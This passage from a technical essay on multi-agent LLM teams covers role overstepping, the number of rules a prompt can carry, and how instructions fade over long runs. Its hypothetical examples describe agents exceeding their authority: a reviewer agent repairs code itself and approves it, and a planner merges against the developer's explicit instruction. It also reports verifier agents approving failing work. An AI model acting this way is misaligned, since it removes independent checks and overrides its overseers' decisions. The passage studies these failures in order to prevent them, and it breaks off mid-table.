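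(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

which is positive only if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). With invented values of 20% for *a* and 10% for *b*, discussion helps only agents that are right less than 67% of the time. If they start at 80%, a round of discussion costs them 4 percentage points. Now suppose that software tests every change of mind, lets all the good ones through and stops nine out of ten bad ones. This reduces *b* to 1% and raises the threshold to about 95%, so the same agents gain about 3 points. The model assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many agents are right, which is unrealistic. It still shows why a reviewer that runs tests can help a good coder, while a reviewer that only comments may talk the coder out of correct code.

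*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with eleven agents, six departments and 300 tasks. It separates the agents' roles mostly through software permissions. Each agent sees only its own tools and has its own login credentials, and the servers reject any call without those credentials. The role prompts for the eight operational agents share a template that gives each agent a job title, a name and an email address, lists the systems it may use, and describes its responsibilities in one line, such as "Use itsm for ticket handling" (itsm is the system for IT requests). The template's six rules require an agent, among other things, to do what it can by itself, delegate only the part outside its responsibility, and pass on all the context the next agent needs. The other three agents review requests on financial, legal and procurement grounds, and their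 template requires them to choose one of six decisions and cite the documents that support it.

Yu and colleagues scored each run by having three language models compare the recorded traces and the changes in the company's databases with reference steps, then taking the majority verdict. This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of a written plan because it concerns what the agents did. On average over the eleven roles, agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did their own part correctly 83% of the time, but the team completed only 53% of the tasks. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 80% and 42%. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks.

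Much of the loss occurred when one agent handed work to another. The knowledge base specialist, which maintains help articles, did worst of the eight operational roles, largely because it often came last in the chain. It did considerably better with the same prompt and tools when a task began with it. Later in the chain, it sometimes received a request to publish an article without the article's text, or no request at all.

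The benchmark cannot show whether dividing the work into roles was worth this trouble. Yu and colleagues designed every task to need at least two departments, and their main results do not include a single agent with access to everything. Such an agent would have needed no handoffs and might have completed more tasks. A company could still prefer the divided team because it limits damage, even if it makes the work slower or worse. A customer service agent that makes a mistake, or that a customer tricks, has no access to the personnel system.

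In the shop's team, only the agents' context windows are separate. Apart from any benefit of that separation, the roles can improve the work only if the prompts lead each agent to do its own job and leave the other jobs alone.

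## Do agents stay within the roles they are given?

Suppose the coder in the online shop's team makes the discount comparison ignore case but mistypes a variable name in a line that runs only when a code is unknown. The coder tries `spring10`, gets €45 and hands the change to the reviewer. The reviewer's test for an unknown code fails, and the reviewer finds the typo. Rule 3 requires it to report the fault, but it fixes the typo itself. It then runs all 41 tests, which pass, and approves the change, and the planner merges it.

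This is role overstepping, in which an agent does work or makes decisions assigned to another agent. Customers may never notice, because the repair is probably right. But the only agent that examined the repair is the one that made it, so if the tests miss a mistake, nobody else is likely to find it. Rule 9 doesn't help, since it cancels an approval only when `src/` changes afterwards, and the reviewer made its edit just before approving.

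Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, also give the example of a reviewer that edits code. They define overstepping as doing something that another agent's role prompt describes as that agent's responsibility, so a reviewer that edits a settings file would not be overstepping if no other agent's role prompt covered that file. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, use a broader definition that covers any message in which an agent exceeds its role's authority, such as by making a change that nobody approved. Agents with identical jobs can overstep too. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) considers agents that share a queue of incidents, where each has its own incident to resolve but the software lets it act on all of them.

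### Measuring overstepping by the similarity of texts

Counting oversteps usually means that a person or a language model has to read transcripts and judge them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, propose a score that a program can compute. A language model first converts each role description and each agent's transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar content. The program then compares agent *i*'s behaviour, *b*ᵢ, with every role description *r*ⱼ by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

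*s*ᵢⱼ = cos(*b*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

A function called softmax turns each agent's similarities into positive shares that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/τ)

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. If each agent's transcript resembled its own role description and no other, the table of shares *P* would be the identity matrix *I*, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The program subtracts *I* from *P* and takes the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. The role clarity score is

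*C* = 1 / (1 + ‖*P* − *I*‖)

For example, a coder might have shares of 0.8 for its own role and 0.2 for the reviewer's, while the reviewer has shares of 0.3 for the coder's role and 0.7 for its own. Subtracting the identity matrix leaves the rows (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.3). Their squared entries add up to 0.26, so the norm is about 0.51 and the score is about 0.66. The score would be 1 if both agents kept perfectly to their roles, 0.5 if the program couldn't distinguish their behaviour and every share was 0.5, and one third if they swapped roles completely.

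The score depends on the temperature, τ, as well as on what the agents do. If both agents have a similarity of 0.6 with their own role and 0.5 with the other's, they score 0.51 when τ is 1 and 0.65 when τ is 0.1, even though their behavior is the same.

A more serious weakness is that similar wording is only a rough sign of what an agent did. The reviewer's one-letter repair would barely change a transcript full of test results and comments, so it would have little effect on the score. A reviewer that explained at length how the coder should rewrite the function might score worse, even though it never edited a file.

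### Training agents to keep to their roles

Zhou and colleagues tested their measure on ChatDev, where most overstepping occurred in the opening conversation between the chief executive and the chief product officer about what to build. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected conversations in which both agents had kept to their roles and to the required format, selecting them by the marker that ChatDev's agents use to declare a conclusion. They then fine-tuned the models on these conversations. The training also penalised an agent for having a low share *p*ᵢᵢ for its own role. To see what this penalty contributed, they repeated the training without it.

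The overstepping rates below are shares of 500 programming tasks in which an agent overstepped at least once within ten turns.

| | Qwen2.5 7B: overstepping | Qwen2.5 7B: clarity score | Llama 3.1 8B: overstepping | Llama 3.1 8B: clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.53 | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Trained on examples, with the penalty | 8.4% | 0.91 | 0.2% | 0.85 |
| Trained on examples alone | 10.6% | 0.52 | 0.0% | 0.53 |

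The examples produced almost all of the effect. They also reduced overstepping on Llama to zero, while the clarity score stayed close to 0.5, the value for two agents whose behaviour the program cannot distinguish. The score is probably not a good measure of overstepping if overstepping can disappear without changing it.

The large increase with the penalty is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the models were trained to raise the score. According to the published algorithm, the program computes the embedding of an agent's behaviour with the newly trained parameters and the embeddings of the role descriptions with the old ones. Training could therefore bring the two embeddings closer together partly by changing how the model represents a text, without changing what the agent writes.

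The overstepping rate depends on how strictly the researchers read the conclusion marker. For untrained Qwen, the rate was 46.4% when they accepted only the exact marker and 67.0% when they also accepted a badly formatted one. After training with the penalty, the two figures were 8.4% and 9.0%, so some of what the models learned was evidently formatting.

### What keeping to a role is worth

The software improved little when agents overstepped less. Zhou and colleagues report that the "task success rate" rose from 0.677 to 0.691 on Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.676 on Llama. These figures come from a different collection of tasks, 1,200 descriptions of software to build, on which overstepping fell even further, from 81% to 16% and from 62% to zero. The "task success rate" averages how much of the code is free of placeholders, how many of the programs compile, and how closely the software's text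 resembles the request. None of these measures whether a program did what the user wanted. On Qwen, the share of programs that compiled fell from 97.1% to 95.6%.

I would not infer from this that roles are unimportant, because how much a role boundary matters depends on what it protects. When ChatDev's product officer settles a question that belonged to the chief executive, one copy of a model makes a decision that another copy would have made. But when the shop's reviewer repairs the code, the team loses its only independent check.

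Yang and colleagues found a larger difference in ChatDev on the same Qwen model. Tasks with overstepping scored 20.75% lower on quality and took 86% longer than tasks without it. Overstepping may not have caused these differences, since a confusing request could both make agents lose track of their roles and lead to a poor program. Reducing overstepping and measuring the results is more informative. Yang and colleagues did this in several ways, and the table gives the share of tasks that still contained at least one overstep.

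| Method | ChatDev, Qwen2.5 7B | MetaGPT, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original role prompts | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| Role prompts with examples of keeping to the role and overstepping | 25.9% | 18.8% |
| A model judges each reply and has the agent rewrite it if necessary | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 19.3% |
| Activation steering | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it writes. Yang and colleagues ran the model on the same material with and without a role prompt, and averaged the differences between the two internal states into a vector *v*. They also trained a small detector to estimate the probability *p* that the agent is overstepping. At each step, the software replaces the state *h* with

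*h*′ = *h* + α*pv*

where α sets the overall strength. In effect, this amplifies the influence of the role prompt whenever the agent seems likely to ignore it. Quality scores rose by 10.0–11.1%, and the teams finished 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. That is better evidence that overstepping is costly, although steering may have improved the agents' work in other ways too.

Developers can't steer or inspect closed models this way, but they can add examples to the prompt. That alone reduced the share of tasks with overstepping by 39% in ChatDev and 26% in MetaGPT. Developers can also run checks outside the model. Maliha and colleagues check messages before they enter the shared conversation, and report that agents keep to their roles better and get better task results than with prompting.

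Most of these numbers come from small models that were already old when the studies appeared. Size seems to matter, since Yang and colleagues measured overstepping rates of 35.8% on Qwen2.5 14B and 55.9% on a much smaller model. Even the lower rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a current frontier model would leave its role.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Reported rates of overstepping can differ widely even for the same system, model and task collection. For ChatDev with untrained Qwen2.5 7B on the software descriptions, Zhou and colleagues report overstepping in 81% of cases and Yang and colleagues in 43%. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined several systems, including ChatDev, and put disobedience of role specifications at only 1.5%.

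One reason is that Zhou and Yang give the share of tasks with at least one overstep, while Cemri and colleagues divide all the failures they found among 14 kinds. A run with one overstep and four other failures would count as one task with an overstep in the first statistic, but in the second it would add one failure to role disobedience and five to the total.

This can't be the whole explanation. If 43% of runs contained role disobedience and it made up only 1.5% of all failures, the average run would have about 29 failures. That is impossible if each of the 14 kinds of failure counts at most once per run. The mix of systems also lowers the figure, because more than a third of the 1,642 transcripts come from a system for solving mathematics problems, where agents have less of each other's work to take over.

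Much of the rest is probably due to how failures are classified. Cemri and colleagues count it as role disobedience when ChatDev's product officer ends a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. But their list also includes ending a task too early and ignoring another agent's input, and a language model labeling transcripts could reasonably put the same event in either of those categories. So a low share for role disobedience doesn't mean that agents rarely overstep their roles.

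*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives another figure, 3.8%, for "role issues", which are problems with the software of such systems. Most involve faulty role assignment, and a few involve wrong role labels in the saved history, so the figure is weak evidence about whether an agent with a clear role keeps to it.

### Boundaries set by the operating system

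*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by giving the same roles to two teams and letting software enforce the boundaries for only one of them. The roles are a planner, an executor and a verifier, which correspond closely to the shop's three agents. In the enforced version, each agent works in its own container, a closed-off part of the computer that holds only the files and tools for its role. The planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit or run anything. The executor edits and runs the program but sees only a short summary of the task, so it depends on the planner for details. The verifier reads the requirements, the program and the executor's test logs and writes the verdict, but it cannot change the program or run a test.

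In the prompt-only version, the agents shared their tools and message history. Kim and colleagues planned 450 runs on 25 tasks with models from three families, and kept 400 after excluding invalid runs. An automatic grader decided whether the finished work passed.

| | Prompt only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 150 | 148 |
| Runs that passed | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Average share of turns that broke a role rule | 6.4% | 6.2% |
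| Verifier's attempts to edit the code | 256 | 72 |
| Times the executor did the planning | 261 | 416 |

Enforcement made no significant difference to the pass rate, though with about 150 runs on each side the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. With enforcement, the verifier tried to take over the executor's work far less often. But the combined count of the two kinds of overstep in the table fell only from 517 with prompts alone to 488 with enforcement, so much of the overstepping moved from the verifier to the executor. A container that blocks file edits can't stop an executor from working out its own plan. It may even encourage this, because an executor that can't read the requirements has to guess what is missing.

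There is some doubt about the cause because the prompt-only agents could both read each other's messages and use each other's tools, and either could have led the verifier to edit. Kim and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a third version that had enforced permissions and a shared history, but they lost 48 of its 150 runs and call the result inconclusive. They also counted attempts rather than runs, so a few runs in which the verifier tried repeatedly could account for much of the gap.

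A verifier that stays in its role may still do the job poorly. In a larger experiment that mixed models from three companies, verifiers approved 49.4% of the failing work on which they gave a verdict. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the executor's evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim to have finished. In another experiment, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, but that experiment used only Gemini-3 Flash, the most lenient of the three models. The shop's reviewer also has an advantage over these verifiers because it can run the tests itself.

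A verifier can do harm even when it stays within its role. In one repair to the web framework Django, the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke a working test while adding it. Across 155 tasks, the team's average score was only 0.5 points above that of a single agent with full access, a difference that was not significant. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks that were hardest for the single agent, and 7 to 10 points lower on the easiest three fifths.

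A grading formality can make roles look more valuable than they are. *TeamBench*'s default grader fails any run without a signed verdict, which single agents often omit. In a separate reanalysis of a smaller set of released runs, *Global Coherence* (2026) found that the team passed 35.4% of the time and a fully informed single agent 15.9%. When it ignored missing verdicts, as Kim and colleagues do in their own ranking, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference was no longer significant.

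Enforcing a boundary also requires permissions that match it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* argues that real systems cannot adjust permissions to every task, so agents should respect their assignments even when nothing forces them to. Adjusting permissions this way is difficult, though perhaps not impossible. The shop's developer could keep the reviewer out of `src/` with one file permission. But if two coders were repairing different faults in that folder, both would need to write to it, and the developer would have to rely on their prompts to keep each from changing the other's work.

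## How many rules can one prompt carry?

The online shop's prompt has only twelve rules, but each one is another opportunity for the team to go wrong. If an agent keeps each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and keeping one rule has no bearing on keeping the others, the probability that it keeps all of them is

*p*ⁿ

When *p* is 98%, an agent follows all the rules 82% of the time if there are 10, 45% if there are 40 and 13% if there are 100. If *k* agents work under the same rules, the exponent becomes *nk*, because each agent can break any of them.

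For three agents and twelve rules, this gives 0.98³⁶, or 48%. That is too low for the shop, where half the rules apply to only one agent. Rule 1 applies to the planner, rules 2, 5 and 6 to the coder, and rules 3 and 7 to the reviewer. The other six apply to all three, so the team has 6 + 3 × 6 = 24 obligations. At 98% each, it meets all of them in 62% of runs. To reach 90%, it would have to meet each one 99.6% of the time.

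The 98% figure is invented. The formula also counts each rule once per run, but an agent has to obey a rule such as "log every action" dozens of times and may comply less as the run goes on. More fundamentally, *p* depends on *n*.

### Testing the formula

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt, including a word-count range, a number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule, and the table shows the share of essays that followed all of them.

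| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

If Claude Sonnet 5 kept every rule independently and equally often, its result at ten rules would mean that it kept each one 99.4% of the time. The formula would then predict that 77% of essays would be flawless at 40 rules, but only 24% were, which corresponds to 96.5% per rule. The per-rule rate fell even though the longer lists consist mostly of word rules, which are easier than the five fixed ones.

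Eliav's preprint has not been peer reviewed, but an earlier study had similar results. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the formula on prompts with ten writing rules. The first multiplied the rates at which a model followed each rule when it was the only one, and the predicted share of flawless answers was off by 34 percentage points on average. The second used the rates at which the model followed each rule alongside the nine others, which reduced the error to 2 points. In a separate programming test, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a line-length limit 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but only 20% and 2% of the time when there were five other rules.

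Rules seem to fail more or less independently, but each fails more often in a longer list. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve rules. For each pair of rules, she computed φ, a correlation that is 0 when the two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. The average was 0.067. The clearest exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences also spoils an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word.

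Even so, putting an average rate into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. With eight rules, Vasileva's models kept the average rule about 41% of the time. The formula therefore predicts flawless answers less than 0.1% of the time (0.41⁸), but 5.7% of answers were flawless. The average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones. Suppose one model keeps each rule 90% of the time and another 10%. Their average is 50%, so the formula predicts 0.4% (0.5⁸), but the first model gets all eight right 43% of the time, which makes about 22% for the two together. Some failures, such as refusals, also ruin a whole answer at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts that they failed.

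A developer who wants to know what share of runs follow every rule therefore has to count them directly. Harada and colleagues found that about 500 test prompts, with one to ten rules each, were enough for a stable estimate of how that share declines as rules are added.

### Five thousand keywords and seven mixed rules

Developers sometimes repeat the rule of thumb that a model can follow 150 to 200 instructions. It comes from a test called IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) present in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. They asked 20 models from seven providers to write a business report that included every word on a list, which ranged from 10 to 500 words. With 500 words on the list, the best model included only 68% of them.

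*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes three ways accuracy declined as the number of instructions grew. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost flawless up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. When there were many instructions, most errors were words the model left out, which are easy to overlook because the report still reads well without them.

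The earlier keyword limit no longer holds for newer models. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring agents, repeated the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of 5,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 and then often used up its output allowance on reasoning before it wrote a report. Apart from one dip, GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, missing about 50. The samples were small, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total.

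GPT-5.5 also did best in Vasileva's test, but it broke at least one rule in more than half of its answers once the prompt had seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models broke rules that often with three rules or fewer.

The two results are compatible because they concern very different rules. A required word can go anywhere and nothing written later undoes it, whereas the number of paragraphs depends on the whole text. Models included mandatory words 98% of the time when Vasileva set no other rule, and 80% on average over all her prompts. For the number of paragraphs, the rate fell from 100% to 40%. Overall, compliance fell twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about words.

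Seven is not a general limit either, because Vasileva's 36 kinds of rule include puzzles that few developers would set, such as writing a sentence that correctly states its own length. The results also depended on the output limit. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when she raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. On the other hand, her program accepted answers that followed a rule only in form. Of the answers that passed the rule requiring code blocks, 82% contained blocks with no code.

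Kutomanov tries to solve the problem of units by making every rule the same kind. The model copies a meaningless text, replacing certain words with others, and a program checks each replacement. "Capacity" is the largest number of replacement rules at which the model still gets a chosen share of replacements right. For a share of 95%, it was 37 to 38 rules, or 18 to 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Kutomanov has so far measured only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the method is more interesting than the number. A developer would also have to work out how many replacement rules are equivalent to an instruction like "do not hand over until you have run the program".

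*AGENTIF* (2025) uses instructions from real agent applications, which makes its test closer to a specification prompt. The instructions average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints, nearly the same number as the shop's rules. According to Kutomanov's review, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. If the formula held, that model would follow each constraint about 90% of the time. Models had the most trouble with complicated conditions and tool descriptions, both of which are common in specification prompts. Current models would probably do better than the 2025 models tested.

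*AGENTIF* recommends splitting a task into parts with shorter instructions. This can raise *p*, because each agent works from a shorter list. The exponent stays the same, since three agents with eight rules each have as many rules to follow as one agent with 24. The shop's developer loses some of the benefit of shorter lists by sending all twelve rules to every agent.

### Rules that conflict

A longer list also contains more pairs of rules that might clash. A list of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the shop's twelve rules make 66 pairs and 40 rules would make 780. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) identify growing conflict between instructions as an important reason compliance falls as a prompt approaches ten instructions.

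Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models up to 20 instructions, chosen at random from a pool of 22 and not checked for compatibility. When there was only one instruction, each model followed it about 96% of the time. When there were 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

Some of that loss was unavoidable. Fifteen of the 231 possible pairs are logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150, and a random set of 20 instructions contains about twelve of the fifteen. Anand and Chattaraj count the instruction to answer in JSON, a strict data format, as incompatible with nine others, the most of any instruction. In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and wrote valid JSON, which broke four others, including one that required a Markdown heading and one that required a closing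 line outside the data. In a set of 20, a model that obeys the JSON instruction breaks about eight others, while a model that ignores it breaks only that one. The gap between the three models may therefore partly reflect which of the conflicting instructions each one followed.

Other pairs of rules could be followed together, but models did poorly at following both. For example, no answer had both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions. Anand and Chattaraj put the share of such pairs at about 12%, although their confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%.

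Vasileva found hardly any interference of this kind, but her program discarded incompatible sets of rules before the test, including about 98% of random combinations of twelve rules. Her result applies to lists whose conflicts have already been removed, and few developers can claim that for a file that several teams have added to.

Rewriting a list of instructions might expose subtle conflicts. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list once. It grouped related instructions, merged overlapping ones, stated which should prevail in a conflict, and added a reminder to check every item before finishing. On lists of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised compliance by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself lost 1.2 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. At 20 instructions, lengthening or reordering the prompt raised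 GPT-5-mini's compliance by only about one point, so the rewriting itself seems to have helped. In a smaller test on larger models, GPT-5.5 gained 4 points, while Claude Opus and Gemini Pro lost 2 and 1. Rewriting thus mainly helps weaker models, and only to a limited extent, since GPT-5-mini still followed only 32% of 20 instructions.

A developer can also have the model correct its answer afterwards. Elder and colleagues gained up to 7 points this way when the prompt had two instructions and up to 4 when it had ten. In Vasileva's test, a second pass raised the share of flawless answers by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did nothing for Claude Opus 4.7. Telling models to plan first gave no consistent benefit. Five separate attempts helped only about two-fifths as much as they would have if they had been independent, because a model tended to fail the same prompts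 each time.

### Order, format and placement

The order of rules in a short list seems to matter little. When Vasileva shuffled the rules in each prompt, a rule's position had almost no relation to whether the model followed it. Order can matter more in longer lists. With 150 to 200 keywords, the models in IFScale missed words in the last third of the list noticeably more often than in the first third. With far more keywords, they missed words evenly throughout.

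No order suits every model. Kutomanov's review cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 favoured words early in the list and Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. It also cites Zeng and colleagues, who found that several models did better when the hardest constraints came first. When Anand and Chattaraj sorted 20 instructions by category without rewording them, Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 63% to 50%. A developer who reorders a long prompt should therefore test it again, even if no rule has changed.

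Eliav compared four formats: Markdown, plain text, prose and a table. None was reliably best, and in all of them almost no essays were flawless by 80 rules. Qwen 35B did somewhat better with plain text than with Markdown, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. Format mattered more for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did worse with prose and tables. With 40 rules, it followed 18 percentage points fewer of them in prose than in plain text. Many of its failed answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its private checking of the rules.

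Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. At 160 rules, this raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. These effects are large enough to be worth testing on the model a team uses, but much smaller than the effect of having 80 rules instead of 20.

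Repeating a rule may be more useful than moving it. According to Kutomanov's review, Mittal (2026) combined rules about the form of an answer with a demanding second task. Compliance fell most for rules that apply at the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90–100%. Mittal also found that one rule about form cut a model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

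### Why model judges give higher scores

The studies by Eliav, Vasileva, and Anand and Chattaraj all used programs to check compliance. Many others use a language model, which is more convenient and can assess rules about tone or content. When Harada and colleagues compared the two methods on prompts with ten rules, their program found that 21.3% of answers followed every rule, while GPT-4o judged that 65.7% did.

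An answer counts as flawless only if it breaks no rule, so a judge can pass a flawed answer by overlooking a single violation. If the two methods assessed the same answers, GPT-4o must have approved at least 56% of the flawed ones. With five rules, the program rated 57.4% of answers flawless and GPT-4o rated 81.5% flawless, so GPT-4o approved at least 57% of the flawed ones. As the list grew, there were more flawed answers for GPT-4o to approve, but it may not have become worse at catching them, since these minimum rates are almost identical.

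In the shop, if the developer asks an agent to check whether its teammates followed all twelve rules, the agent's approval would be weak evidence that they did, especially for rules that agents break by leaving something out.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Most of these experiments concern a single piece of text, but McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested an instruction file in actual programming sessions. The file, CLAUDE.md, contained an instruction for Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan varied the length of the file, the position of the instruction, the number of files and whether another file contradicted it, then counted the comments in 1,650 sessions.

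None of the four made a detectable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 60% of the time with a file of 25 lines, 65% with 100, 68% with 250 and 64% with 500. Compliance ranged from 62% to 68% across five positions in the file. The experiment was large enough to rule out position effects of more than about 6 points, but not smaller ones. No agent wrote the comment without the file, so the instruction worked, though far from always.

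This result does not contradict the studies of rule counts, because McMillan measured compliance with only one rule. Most of the added lines were ordinary project guidance and did not call for anything else on the first line of a function, where the comment had to go. Length alone may do little harm if the added lines don't affect the same piece of work. The experiment does not support Anthropic's advice to keep these files under 200 lines as a way to get a single simple rule obeyed. Shorter files could still save money or make conflicts easier to spot.

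In the test of contradictory instructions, the second file forbade comments inside functions, except for documentation. Compliance with the original instruction was 64% with or without this prohibition, so the conflict evidently had little effect on whether the agent complied. But every time the agent wrote the comment, it broke the other rule, and a developer who looked only at the comments would have missed that.

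The type of work mattered much more. Agents wrote the comment in 84% of functions when they built a button and in 45% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82% on the same file, compared with 68% for Sonnet. But Opus ran on a newer version of Claude Code and sometimes asked a question instead of writing code, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone.

McMillan cites a controlled test of whether such files improve the work. Researchers at ETH Zurich gave agents real Python tasks with and without instruction files. The files tended to lower the share of tasks that agents completed and raised costs by more than 20%. The researchers did not establish which parts of the files caused this. Harada and colleagues found less harm in their programming test, where the share of programs that passed stayed fairly stable as style rules were added. A project may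 also want rules whose benefits don't show up in tests of whether code works, such as one requiring a licence notice in every file.

### Shortening the shop's prompt

The shop's developer can take rules out of the prompt by dropping them or by having software do what they require. The easiest rules to move to software are those that apply to all three agents and that a program can check without understanding the task. The changes in the table are cumulative, starting from the full prompt, and the rate is still the invented 98% per obligation.

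| Change | Rules it takes out of the prompt | Obligations left | Chance of meeting all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24 | 62% |
| The harness keeps the record of actions | 10, 11 | 18 | 70% |
| The merge command checks for an approval of the current version | 8, 9 | 12 | 78% |
| File permissions separate the roles | 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 83% |
| The harness runs all the tests before an approval | 7 | 8 | 85% |

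The logging rules are the first candidates for removal because the harness can already save every tool call. Dropping them also ends the conflict between rules 2 and 10 over `log.md`. If the developer wants the agents to explain their reasons, writing a short note at each handoff would take less work than writing a line after every action.

Rule 9 is also a good choice, because a program only has to compare the version the reviewer approved with the version about to go live. The same check covers rule 8, provided the harness has run the tests and the approval does not rest on the reviewer's word.

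Permissions replace most of rules 1 to 3, but the planner could still write a complete function in `plan.md`. A short description of each role is also worth keeping in the prompt, because without it the coder may waste time trying to edit a test file that it can't change.

That leaves rules 4, 5, 6 and 12. Software can fill in the task and the changed files in a handoff message, but an agent still has to say what remains unsettled. An agent also has to recognise work outside its role, decide whether a plan states the expected result, and run the part of the program it changed. Only the coder needs rules 5 and 6, so the developer can leave them out of the other two prompts.

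## Do written rules hold over a long run and against the pull of the task?

Suppose the shop's team, which can repair a discount code in a few minutes, spends a whole day moving the shop to a new payment provider. In the morning, the developer tells the planner not to merge anything that day until the developer has looked at it. By evening, the planner has read hundreds of files, messages and test reports. The reviewer approves the work, and the planner merges it without asking the developer.

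The planner may have merged despite the instruction for one of two reasons. The instruction may have lost its influence, because too much text had piled up after it or because the harness had replaced the morning's messages with a summary. Or the instruction may still have had influence, but the planner merged anyway because merging was the only step left to finish the job. Repeating the instruction just before the merge should help in the first case and may do little in the second, so it is also a way to tell the two apart.

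### Rules that fade with distance

Gamage (2026), cited in *Governance Decay* (2026), found that rules about what to leave out lose force as a conversation gets longer, and attributes this to diluted attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weights each earlier piece of text when computing the next one. In a longer run, that weight is spread over more text, which can leave less for a rule.

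Results from MMMT-IF, a 2024 test, suggest that much of the difficulty lies in finding the rules again. According to Kutomanov's review, three models answered questions about images in conversations of up to 20 turns, while the user kept adding rules about the form of the answers. The share of rules the models followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Part of this fall was due to the number of rules, which rose to as many as six late in a conversation. But repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average, so the models could follow many of the rules they had been breaking.

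In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) more carefully separated the effects of conversation length and number of constraints. They collected constraints from real conversations, such as a demand that all responses be snarky, and simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. A turn counted as successful if a language model judged that the answer met every constraint then in force. The table shows how far the success rate fell between the first turn and the last.

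| How the constraints arrived | Average of all models | Best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

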